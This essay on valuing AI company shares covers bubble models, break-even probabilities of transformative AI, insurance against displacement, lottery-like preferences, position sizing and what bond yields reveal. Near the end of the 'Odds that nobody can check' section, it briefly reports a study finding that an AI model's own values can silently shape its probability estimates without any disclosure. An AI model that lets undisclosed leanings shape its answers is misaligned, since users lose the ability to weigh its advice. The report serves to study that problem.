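
In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) argued that the whole Nasdaq index may have been fairly priced at its peak on March 10, 2000, because investors were unusually uncertain about how profitable technology companies would be.

They first illustrate the idea with the dividend formula. At a discount rate of 20 percent, a share worth 50 times its dividend needs dividend growth of 18 percent if growth is certain. If growth is instead uncertain and evenly spread, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of 13.06 percent is enough. But that spread runs from about 6 to 19.99 percent, so the example depends on growth rates extremely close to the discount rate.

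Their full model uses the ratio of share prices to book value (a company's net worth in its accounts), since many technology companies paid no dividends. It also assumes a one-in-twenty chance each year that competition wipes out Nasdaq's extra profits, so they last twenty years on average. On March 10 Nasdaq's ratio was 8.55. Suppose investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points more on their book value than older companies, and wanted an extra return of 3 percent a year for holding shares in general. With no uncertainty about those extra profits, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points, the model gives the actual ratio of 8.55.

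One can match almost any price by assuming enough uncertainty, so Pástor and Veronesi looked for an independent check. More uncertainty should also make prices more volatile, because investors revise their estimates more with each piece of news. Their assumptions implied volatility of about 47 percent a year. Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41 percent that March and averaged 47 percent over the year. The companies whose prices took the most uncertainty to explain also tended to have the most volatile shares.

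This is a real test, and Amazon's valuation in Schwartz and Moon's model failed a similar one. But the test can't distinguish careful investors who are uncertain from excited ones who keep changing their minds, because both make prices volatile. The model's results also depend heavily on the return investors require. With uncertainty of 3 points, raising the extra return they want on shares from 3 to 5 percent cuts the ratio from 7.41 to 4.21.

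The model worked less well for some individual companies. To explain the prices of Amazon and Priceline, Pástor and Veronesi had to assume that both would earn about 10 percentage points more than older companies, although both were making huge losses. Yahoo's price implied a one in 152 chance that it would be as profitable over the next twelve years as Microsoft had been over the previous twelve. Pástor and Veronesi found this plausible, perhaps rightly. Yahoo did not match Microsoft's success, and in 2017 it sold its internet business to Verizon for about $4.5 billion.

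Nasdaq fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until April 2015. Pástor and Veronesi explain much of the initial fall as a reasonable response to bad news. Nasdaq companies' profitability dropped from 9 percent in 1999 to −3 percent in 2000. In their model, that drop lowers the price ratio from 6.9 to 3.4 by the end of 2000, close to the actual figure of 3.5.

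The long wait is harder for the theory to explain, but it doesn't refute it. On Pástor and Veronesi's assumptions, the average return should have been about 11 percent a year after inflation, enough to multiply an investment almost fivefold in fifteen years. But if volatility had stayed at 47 percent a year, the typical outcome would have been only to break even, and a few enormous gains would have accounted for the high average. A bad result was therefore quite likely even at a fair price. Spreading money across the index didn't help much, because all its companies depended on the same uncertain technologies. The crash does refute Miller's claim that being wrong is cheap, at least for anyone who had invested money they couldn't afford to lose. Pástor and Veronesi argue that the prices can be explained without assuming investors were irrational, but they don't claim that investors were fully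 rational.

### Rational booms and busts

In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model of rational booms and busts, described earlier, good news about profits raises prices at first. But as the technology's risks spread to the whole economy, they raise the discount rate, which eventually outweighs the good news.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, nobody can see the fall coming because nobody knows which technologies will succeed. A new technology has only about a 2 percent chance of wide adoption. Historians who study only the successes see a boom and a bust each time, but across all the simulated histories, investors earn the return they expected. The Nasdaq roughly followed this boom-and-bust pattern, quadrupling between 1996 and March 2000 and then losing the whole gain. Pástor and Veronesi also found that American railroad shares fell 58.3 percent between June 1853 and October 1857, while other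 shares fell 33.9 percent.

Pástor and Veronesi's best evidence is that Nasdaq shares became about twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market between 1997 and 2002. Their model predicts this, and theories of investor mania usually don't. But in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) explain why the model produces a fall in prices only if the adoption date is fixed. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change adoption from "never" to "now", so the risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, the risk rises smoothly and share prices usually keep rising too. Pástor and Veronesi examined this case, but reported the price-to-book ratio, which still rises and falls.

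Gutierrez and Ready also tested the 2009 model against the dot-com crash. Under that model, share prices should have started falling while expected profits were still rising, but the two collapsed together. In March 2026 they found AI companies' prices and profits rising together, which doesn't fit the model either. The early December fall in AI shares followed weak revenue figures from OpenAI, and bad news can explain a sell-off without the model. This criticism doesn't affect the 2004 argument about convexity, which doesn't depend on when the economy adopts a technology.

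Even if the 2009 model were correct, it wouldn't justify spending on data centers. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it has no implications for investment, and that companies in the 1990s clearly built too much internet infrastructure. It also wouldn't help anyone predict a crash. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, says on its blog that research on past technological revolutions points to a likely correction in share prices. But if investors could see a correction coming, they would sell now and prices would fall, unless many of them were mistaken.

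### What an option claim has to include

One objection is that defenders of an expensive share can use this argument to justify any price, because they can always say that critics have left out some of its option value. Wang and Chen correctly warn that the value of growth options can look like a bubble in a valuation model, but the same warning would apply at twice the price. A lottery ticket also has a limited loss and an enormous possible gain, and it is usually a bad buy. Calling a share an option describes how its gains and losses are distributed, but doesn't show that its price is reasonable.

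According to Thornhill, former Google boss Eric Schmidt asks what a company that reached AGI and then superintelligence would be worth, and answers "a very, very large number." Schmidt thinks AI is underhyped and expects to be proved right in five or ten years. His argument gives a rough date but, like many such arguments, no amount or probability, so nobody could use it to decide whether $500 billion was too much for OpenAI in October 2025, or $1.5 trillion too much for Anthropic a year later.

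A claim can be checked only if it states a payoff in dollars, a probability, a date, and a condition for giving up. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a real-options framework for AI companies based on milestones, which are a natural way to set the date and the condition for giving up. For example, an investor might give a laboratory a one-in-ten chance of earning $500 billion a year by 2033. Others can compare the $500 billion with the $1 trillion to $13 trillion a year that the whole AI industry might plausibly take in, and ask whether one company could keep so much of it.

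Suppose the milestone is $200 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2028, and the investor thinks the laboratory would reach it in 80 percent of the futures in which it eventually succeeds but in only 20 percent of the others. If the laboratory misses the milestone, her estimate of success should fall from 10 percent to about 2.7 percent, and a share whose whole value comes from this payoff should lose almost three quarters of its price. If the laboratory reaches it, her estimate should rise to about 31 percent and the price of that share should roughly triple. If she still thinks the old price is fair after a miss, she has to explain which of her original numbers was wrong.

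The condition for giving up matters even more for the company than for its shareholders. An investor can decide in advance to sell after a missed milestone, but only the company can stop spending on chips. If its managers would keep building whatever the results, because they fear falling behind or have already signed contracts, the company has no real option to abandon the project, and any valuation that assumes it would stop in time is too high.

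## Pricing a small chance of an enormous payoff

An investor who assumes a payoff and a date for transformative AI can use an asset's market price to calculate the break-even probability, which is the chance of transformative AI at which that price is fair. Anyone who thinks the real chance is higher should find the asset cheap. Two people who disagree about the price can also use this calculation to see whether they disagree about the payoff, the date or the probability.

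### A worked example

Take an invented company with a market value of $1 trillion. If AI stays ordinary, the company is worth $0.4 trillion today. If AI becomes transformative, the company will be worth $15 trillion in ten years and will pay its shareholders nothing before then. Suppose for the moment that investors discount future money by 3 percent a year for the wait alone and don't mind risk. Then $15 trillion in ten years is worth 15/1.03¹⁰, or about $11.2 trillion, today. If p is the chance of transformative AI, the price is fair when

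1 = p × 11.2 + (1 − p) × 0.4

The solution is p = 0.6/10.8, or about 6 percent. Buyers pay $0.6 trillion more than the company would be worth in the ordinary future, in exchange for a chance that it will be worth $10.8 trillion more than that ordinary value. Someone who applied Albert Wenger's odds of one in four would value the company at about $3.1 trillion and think it very cheap.

The chance needed to justify the price depends heavily on the inputs. If the company were worth $0.8 trillion in the ordinary future, a 2 percent chance would be enough. If the payoff were $5 trillion instead of $15 trillion, the chance would have to be 18 percent. A delay matters less at such a low discount rate. If the payoff came in twenty years, the chance would have to be about 8 percent.

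### What a dollar is worth in each future

So far the calculation treats a dollar as equally useful in every future, which can't be right. An extra $1,000 helps someone who has just lost her job much more than it helps her after a promotion. The scarcity weight measures how much an extra dollar is worth to investors in a given future, compared with a dollar today. (Economists combine it with the discount for time and call the result the stochastic discount factor.) The usual formula is

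w = (consumption now / consumption then)^a

Here w is the weight and a is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If a is 2, investors who become twice as rich have a weight of (1/2)², or 1/4. The $11.2 trillion then counts for $2.8 trillion, and the break-even probability rises to 0.6/2.4, or about 25 percent. If investors become 25 percent poorer, the weight is (1/0.75)², or 1.78. The payoff then counts for $19.8 trillion, and the break-even probability falls to about 3 percent.

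Justifying the same price for the same company therefore takes either a 3 percent or a 25 percent chance of the payoff, depending on who gets rich from AI. The table shows the same calculation for other payoffs.

| Company's value in ten years if AI is transformative | Investors twice as rich | Investors as rich as now | Investors 25% poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | No chance is high enough | 18% | 10% |
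| $15 trillion | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| $50 trillion | 7% | 2% | 1% |

In the top left cell, the payoff is worth only $0.93 trillion today, so even someone certain of transformative AI shouldn't pay $1 trillion. Risk aversion matters as much as wealth. If investors become twice as rich and the payoff is $15 trillion, the break-even probability is 12 percent when a is 1, but no probability justifies the price when a is 4.

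A bigger boom can even make the shares worth less. Suppose AI does twice as much for everyone, so that the company reaches $30 trillion and investors become four times as rich. The payoff doubles, but its weight falls from 1/4 to 1/16, so the break-even probability rises from 25 to 60 percent. Eric Schmidt's "very, very large number" is therefore an incomplete answer to what a company with superintelligence would be worth, because the value also depends on how rich everyone else would be.

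The 8 percent discount rate in earlier examples covered waiting and risk together. Here it would give a break-even probability of about 9 percent, the same as if investors expected to be about 27 percent richer when the payoff arrived. That gain in wealth may be a reasonable guess for an ordinary boom, but there is no reason to assume it for transformative AI.

If AI kills everyone, the scarcity weight w is zero, because nobody is left to spend the payoff. The formula for w does not cover this case, since it makes w grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If a fifth of transformative futures ended in extinction and investors were as rich as now in the rest, the break-even chance of transformative AI would rise from 5.6 to 7.0 percent.

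Most investors don't know whether they would gain or lose. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to end up twice as rich or 25 percent poorer has an average weight of 1.01, which puts her break-even probability back at about 5.5 percent. Seven eighths of that weight comes from the case where she ends up poorer.

### Insurance and bets on growth

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares as a bet on growth or as insurance against displacement. The bet pays off when everyone is doing well, so buyers need a high average return to justify the risk. At the 25 percent break-even probability, the invented company returns an average of $3.10 for each dollar invested, after allowing for time. The insurance pays off when its buyers have lost income to AI, so the price can be fair even if they lose money on average. At the 3 percent break-even probability, the average return is only 73 cents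 on the dollar. Homeowners accept similar terms when they buy fire insurance, since on average they pay more in premiums than they get back in claims.

Several sources gave Axios the popular version of this idea as a joke, saying that people should invest as a hedge against losing their livelihoods (*AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers*, 2025). The future they worry about resembles a hypothetical scenario quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, where the owners of computing power become enormously rich while real wage growth collapses. For people who work at AI companies, the same shares add to the risk instead of hedging it. A young employee's salary, career and stock may all depend on the same story about AI, so she can lose her job just as her savings fall (Fortune, 2026).

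In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models the insurance idea. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI's productivity that has a small chance of happening each year. A representative household trades public shares, and its willingness to pay sets their prices. A second group, the AI owners, holds private stakes in AI, such as founders' shares and shares in companies not yet listed.

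When a singularity comes, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 75 percent of what it did before (0.5 × 1.5). Public AI companies initially pay 15 percent of all dividends, and the singularity raises this to 32 percent. Because total dividends also grow, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs.

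The household would like to own the private stakes, since those gain most from its loss. It can't buy them, because some belong to founders who aren't selling and others are in companies that don't exist yet. Public AI shares are the closest substitute, so the household bids up their price. Chen argues that most of this premium would disappear if the household could trade the private stakes too. Anthropic's flotation moved a small part of such a stake onto the public market, which in this model should slightly lower the insurance value of other AI shares.

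### Chen's pricing equation and results

The price of any share in the model satisfies

P = average of [β × w × (P′ + D′)]

P is today's price, and P′ and D′ are next year's price and dividend. β (beta), the discount factor for a year's wait, is 0.96, and w is the household's scarcity weight. The average weights each possible outcome next year by its probability.

Chen sets risk aversion at 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household after it loses a quarter of its consumption. Each dollar of AI dividends before the singularity also grows to $3.20 after it, which is worth as much to the household as about $10 before the loss. For other shares, the equivalent figure is $3.80. Even a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity (about 10 percent over ten years) therefore has a large effect on share prices, because the chance recurs every year.

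| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If there were no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times dividends. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap between their valuations because AI shares can protect the household only if it survives.

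The equation also shows that nearly all of the rise to 26.5 times dividends comes from displacement rather than growth. If a singularity raised AI dividends just as much but left the household's share of consumption unchanged, the household would become 50 percent richer. With a 1 percent yearly chance of such a singularity, AI shares would trade at about 9.1 times dividends, slightly less than if AI could never transform anything. The singularity would more than triple their dividends, but at a time when the household hardly needed the money.

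Government transfers reduce the need for insurance. Chen studies them in a much harsher singularity, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls by 95 percent, leaving it with half of what it had. If the government then took 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption for the household and wasted 27 percent of what it took, the household would still end up with 3.5 times its original consumption, because there is so much to redistribute. A credible promise of such transfers would lower the price of AI shares today, even if it did not affect the companies' profits.

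### What the model can and cannot support

The model's price-dividend ratios are far below real ones. US shares as a whole have traded at more than forty times their dividends for most of this century, and many AI companies pay almost no dividends. Chen's ratios are low because the household in his model expects to grow 2 percent richer every year, and so demands a safe interest rate of nearly 13 percent before it will save. The gap between the ratios for AI shares and other shares is more informative than the level of either. Chen notes that the Nasdaq has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with his model, but higher profits explain part of the difference.

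In the harsh case without transfers, the price of AI shares is infinite. A singularity halves the household's consumption, which makes each dollar worth 16 times as much to it, and raises AI dividends about 21-fold. Even if the yearly chance of a singularity is only 0.5 percent, the expected dividends, weighted by their worth to the household, grow faster than the household discounts them. Chen interprets the infinite price as unlimited demand for insurance, but it arises only because his economy can have one singularity after another forever. If there could be only one, the same equation would give an extremely high but finite price of about 163 times dividends.

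Chen's short formula for the price ratio also assumes that every singularity raises AI dividends as much as the first. At a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, it gives a ratio of about 76 for AI shares. The correct ratio is 26.5, because AI companies' share of dividends has less room to grow with each singularity. It is also unclear where wages and income from private stakes come from, since public dividends add up to all consumption in the model.

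AI agents generated the paper, apart from a preface and most of an appendix. Chen gave them a short specification and 25 tests, and they revised the text repeatedly. In the preface, he warns that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. According to that proposition, a sufficiently cautious household would block AI development even if a good singularity were likelier than a bad one, because it couldn't insure against the bad one. Chen says this holds only without extinction risk. He blames his own specification for leaving that risk in, and the agents assigned to find such errors missed it. The error doesn't affect the price ratios, which anyone can recompute from the equation, but it means the paper doesn't prove that cautious investors would rationally stop AI.

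### Where the insurance idea comes from

Economists were studying displacement before anyone applied it to AI shares. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) modeled an economy with overlapping generations, in which innovation cuts existing companies' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The older generation can't insure itself against these losses because part of the gain goes to people too young to have made any deal with those workers. They call this displacement risk, and use it to help explain why shares in fast-growing companies have tended to earn less than cheap shares in established ones.

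Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, found a similar effect within a single generation. Inventors keep part of what their ideas earn, and they can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet. Shareholders therefore miss some of the gains even when they own the company that develops the idea. In the model, investors accept lower average returns on growth companies because those shares do well when new technology makes other people rich at the investors' expense. The effect is stronger if people also mind falling behind their neighbors. In later work, Gârleanu and Panageas (2018), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, treat the whole financial industry as a costly way to share such risks.

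But displacement can also make shares less attractive. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Panageas, Kogan and Garleanu, 2009), an early version of the 2012 paper, stresses that new entrants threaten the profits of all existing companies, which makes people reluctant to own any of them. Today's AI laboratories are existing companies too, so their shares insure a worker against AI only if the winning AI belongs to them rather than to a company founded later.

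If investors valued AI shares as insurance, those shares should earn less than others on average, but so far they have earned more. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely each company's share price moved with the growth of AI use, using data on 380 trillion tokens that passed through the AI marketplace OpenRouter. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 0.604 percentage points a week, or about 37 percent a year.

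This is weak evidence against the insurance idea, because insurance pays when the danger grows. If investors kept revising their view of AI upward during those two years, AI shares would have risen whatever the reason for holding them. Borri and colleagues mention such revisions as one possible explanation. The gap persisted, at 0.343 points a week, when they excluded the weeks in which leading laboratories released new models, so surprise at new releases can't fully explain it. A period in which AI progressed as fast as investors expected would be a better test.

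### Payoffs without a limit

Expected value can fail as a guide to price when the possible payoffs are enormous. The classic case is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many endings. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, but the chance of winning at least $1,000 is only one in 512. *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) reports that people typically offer between $2 and $25 to play.

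David Durand showed in 1957 that a growth share is a version of this game. Discounting a share's dividends at 8 percent is mathematically the same as valuing a game that pays a growing dividend each year and has a 7.4 percent chance of ending each year. If the dividend grows by more than 8 percent a year forever, its growth outweighs the falling chance that the game is still going, and the share's calculated value is infinite. The infinite price in Chen's model arises in the same way.

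Eisdorfer and Giaccotto think the paradox arises partly from the unrealistic assumption that high growth will last. Success attracts competitors, so their model lets a company's growth drift back toward that of the whole economy. The price is then finite however fast the company grows at first, as long as its long-run growth is low enough.

Another answer, from Shapley (1972) in *The Petersburg Paradox*, is that no rational person would believe in the payoff, because no one could pay it. If the bank can pay at most $1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰ dollars), the game is worth $41. A bank a thousand times richer raises that to only $51. AI companies face a similar limit, because the world's economy has to produce whatever they pay out. Valued at twenty times its profits, the invented company would need to earn $750 billion a year to be worth $15 trillion. Profits that large are conceivable if the AI industry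 sells $13 trillion a year, but would be very hard to reach if it sells $1 trillion.

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution was that extra money matters less to the rich. If each doubling of the prize adds the same satisfaction, the infinite game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4. This is the same idea as a scarcity weight with risk aversion of 1. But the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game whose prizes start at $100 and rise to $10,000 and then $100 million.

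Risk aversion above 1 puts a ceiling on the satisfaction wealth can bring, so a bigger prize can't always make up for a small chance of winning it. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling one's wealth adds half as much satisfaction as infinite wealth would, and losing half of it takes away as much as infinite wealth would add. An investor like this would refuse to risk half her wealth for less than an even chance of unlimited riches.

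Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is reasonable. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a fortune large enough to make the expected value favorable. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every response to this problem is hard to accept. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

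Anyone who thinks about such offers has to accept one of three conclusions. The first is recklessness, which means being willing to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. The second is timidity, which means sometimes refusing a vastly better prize because it is very slightly less likely. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity implausible for many goods, and it does seem wrong for something like the number of lives saved. Timidity is much easier to accept for one person's money, and standard finance models with risk aversion above 1 already imply it.

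The case for AI shares resembles Pascal's mugging when a defender answers every doubt about the probability by naming a larger payoff. A 6 percent chance doesn't create that resemblance by itself, because it is about the chance of rolling a total of three with two dice, and people plan for such chances all the time.

### Odds that nobody can check

Nobody can measure the chance of transformative AI through repeated trials, as they could with coin flips, because it will happen once or not at all. In Chen's model, AI shares trade at 15.5 times dividends if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5 percent and at 26.5 times, about 70 percent more, if it is 1 percent. Ten years without a singularity would barely help an investor tell which chance is right. If she began by thinking the two equally likely to be right, she should then give the lower one a probability of 51 percent.

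Milestones such as laboratory revenue could teach her more, but people who disagree about AI usually also disagree about what each milestone would show.

Asking an AI model for the odds doesn't solve the problem, because the model's own values can silently shape its answer. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of this effect, includes questions about whether the AI bubble will burst and whether AGI will arrive by 2035. One recorded answer gave a 30 percent chance of reaching AGI before 2035 mainly by scaling up and refining language models. It mentioned Anthropic and its chief executive only for their beliefs about AGI, and didn't mention any possible bias. A reader can't tell from such an answer whether 30 percent is too high.

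Using a range makes sense when nobody can check a probability. If an investor thinks the chance of transformative AI is between 2 and 15 percent, the invented company is worth between $0.6 trillion and $2.0 trillion to her, assuming she would be no richer or poorer. She can't call a price of $1 trillion a bubble or a bargain, but she could say with some confidence that $5 trillion is too high.

### The taste for lottery tickets

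People also tend to overpay for small chances of large gains, even when they know the odds. *Stocks as Lotteries* (Barberis and Huang, 2007) starts from experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which found that many people prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, although both are worth $5 on average. The same people would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000. They buy both lottery tickets and insurance because they give rare events more weight than the probabilities justify.

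Kahneman and Tversky fitted a formula to such choices. With the value that Barberis and Huang take from the experiments, people treat a 1 percent chance roughly as if it were 4.7 percent, and a 5 percent chance as if it were 12 percent. Someone who believes that transformative AI has a 1 percent chance might therefore come close to acting as if it had the 6 percent that the invented company needs. (People also mind losses about twice as much as they enjoy equal gains, which works in the other direction.)

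Barberis and Huang modelled how this affects share prices. In their model, some investors put a large part of their money into a single lottery-like share for a small chance of becoming very wealthy. They pay so much that the share earns less on average than a safe deposit. The high price can last because betting against the share is costly and exposes other investors to a huge loss if it pays off.

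Newly listed companies are one of Barberis and Huang's main examples. They are usually young, much of their value lies in future growth, and their shares have earned poor long-run returns on average. *Skewness Preference and Market Anomalies* cites several later studies that also link lottery-like shares to high prices and low returns. Anthropic is similar in some ways: it is young, it listed in November, and most of its value lies in future growth. But the lottery-like share in their model is small and unrelated to the rest of the market. AI companies are so large that their fortunes move the whole market, so the result may not apply to them.

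Some people may buy AI shares as insurance against AI reducing their pay, and others because they enjoy betting on a long shot. Both motives lead to high prices and low average returns, so returns alone can't distinguish them. The difference matters for judging whether there is a bubble, because fundamental value includes a fair premium for insurance but not the extra people pay for the thrill of a long shot. Data on who owns the shares might help separate the two. People buying insurance should be those whose pay AI threatens, and they should hold moderate amounts, while people betting on a long shot would put a large part of their savings into one or two companies.

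### How much of a fair bet to hold

Even an investor who thinks AI shares are cheap may have good reason to buy only a few. Suppose she has a risk aversion of 2 and gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance, almost twice the break-even probability. To her, the invented company is worth $1.48 trillion, or 48 percent more than it costs. In today's money, each dollar she invests gains about $10.20 if AI becomes transformative and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. If she puts a fraction f of her wealth into the shares and keeps the rest safe, the best f balances the two:

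10% × 10.2/(1 + 10.2f)² = 90% × 0.6/(1 − 0.6f)²

The left side is what the next dollar invested adds in the good future, and the right side is what it costs in the ordinary one, each multiplied by its scarcity weight. The solution is a holding of about 3.4 percent, which would make her a third richer if AI transformed the economy and 2 percent poorer if it didn't.

A much larger holding can turn a good bet into a bad one. If she could make a long series of independent bets on these terms and put 30 percent of her wealth into each, she would lose about 4 percent of it per bet in the long run. The rare, enormous wins wouldn't make up for her frequent 18 percent losses. With AI she gets only one draw, so she can't count on a win.

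At exactly the break-even probability, an investor whose other wealth doesn't depend on AI should hold nothing, because a fair price gives her no reason to take the risk. But if transformative AI would cost her a quarter of her wealth, she should hold 2.3 percent of it as insurance even at a fair price, which would leave her equally well off in both futures. A young worker's wealth is mostly future pay. If that pay is worth $1 million today, 2.3 percent of it is $23,000, which may be most of her savings.

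These percentages depend on the same uncertain odds as the price. If the investor who held 3.4 percent later decided that the chance was only 5 percent, she should sell all her shares in the company. Many people who never chose to bet on AI already hold more than 3.4 percent of their savings in companies that depend on it, because they own US index funds. If those shares paid off like the invented company's, believing in a 10 percent chance of transformative AI would give most of them no reason to buy more.

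## What bond yields, share prices and capital spending say about investors' beliefs

Someone who expects transformative AI has reason to change how much she saves, as well as her holdings of AI shares. She can save less if she thinks she will soon be rich, but has reason to save more if she fears for her job. Either choice affects the price of safe assets such as US government bonds, which pay the same amount whichever AI laboratory succeeds. Bond prices may therefore contain information about AI that AI share prices do not. The spending plans of the largest technology companies offer separate evidence, because their managers are committing money based on what they expect AI to earn.

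### The interest-rate test

The real interest rate is the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation. Suppose a bond costs $1 and pays 1 + r dollars in a year, adjusted for inflation. Buyers multiply that payment by its scarcity weight and discount it for the wait. The price is fair when

1 = (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ) · (1 + g)^γ]

Here ρ (rho) measures impatience and g is the growth of consumption. Risk aversion, which was a in the earlier formula for the scarcity weight, is written γ (gamma) here, as economists usually do in this test. For small rates the equation simplifies to

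r = ρ + γg

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this standard formula to test whether investors expect transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Real rates in their data never passed 5 percent. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year bond with a real return of −2.4 percent a year. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI unlikely within 30 to 50 years or had badly mispriced long-term bonds.

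A fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings will save less. Uncertainty about growth does the opposite, since people save more as a precaution. With both effects, the formula becomes

r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²s²

where m is the yearly chance of extinction and s is the standard deviation of growth. In normal times the last term hardly matters. With γ at 2 and s at 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If AI raised s to 14 points, it would lower the rate by almost 4 points, about as much as an increase in expected growth from 2 to 4 percent would raise it.

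This version assumes that surprises about growth follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a technology that either transforms the economy or doesn't. Consider a ten-year bond, again with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, when there is a 10 percent chance that the economy grows by 30 percent a year for the decade and a 90 percent chance that it grows by 2 percent. Expected growth is 4.8 percent, so the simple formula gives a rate of 5.8 percent, but the correct rate is 4.0 percent. People would be about 14 times as rich after a boom and would hardly need the bond's payment, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the case where growth is 2 percent.

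The effect therefore has an upper limit. AI could make money useless by killing everyone or by making everyone limitlessly rich, and a bond is worth something only if neither has happened. The most this possibility can add to a starting rate of 3 percent is as follows:

| Chance that money becomes useless before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year real rate | Added to a 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
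| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |

The test is therefore good at ruling out a widespread belief that AI will probably be transformative within ten years, but it can easily miss a belief that AI might be. It also can't distinguish optimists from pessimists, because expecting limitless wealth and expecting extinction both lower bond prices.

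Chow and colleagues checked the theory against inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Taken literally, this pattern and the US rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6 percent a year. But they ran no formal tests and warn that their ten-year periods overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together. Other economists, who mostly used short-term rates or different measures of inflation, have found a weak or even negative relationship. None of the four countries has ever grown by 30 percent a year, so using the pattern to judge whether investors expect explosive growth relies heavily on the theory.

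One theoretical objection, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth can give people things they could not buy before, not only more of what they already buy. If AI produced a treatment that added twenty healthy years to people's lives, a dollar saved for it might be worth more than a dollar spent today, even to someone who had become much richer. Interest rates would then rise less than the formula predicts, or not at all.

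### Real yields at the end of 2026

A bond's yield is the yearly return it offers at its current price, so yields rise when prices fall. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. It reached 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chow and colleagues had pointed out that anyone who thought investors were underestimating AI could bet on rising real rates. That bet would probably have made money.

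The rise in real yields doesn't show that investors expect transformative AI. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, a real yield of 2.91 percent implies growth of about 1.9 percent a year, which is ordinary. If AI accounted for the entire 1.3-point rise since 2022, the present yield would imply about a 12 percent chance that AI will make money useless within ten years. Albert Wenger's one-in-four odds, read as a chance of that outcome, would have raised the yield by about 3 points.

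But other forces have also moved yields. Most of the recent rise came in 2026, when the ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, went from about 4.3 percent early in the year to above 5.3 percent in October, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links August's high real yields to heavy bond sales by both governments and AI companies. A company that borrows to build data centers pushes up interest rates even if its lenders expect nothing unusual from AI. The net effect on rates may be small so far, because lower investment in housing has offset the data center boom, according to Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

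*Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) cites a measure suggesting that the surge in yields mainly reflects expectations of stronger growth. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames government deficits instead. He treats the fall in AI shares in early November, when investors began to worry about tougher rules for data centers, as a natural experiment. He argues that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have dropped then, but they hardly moved.

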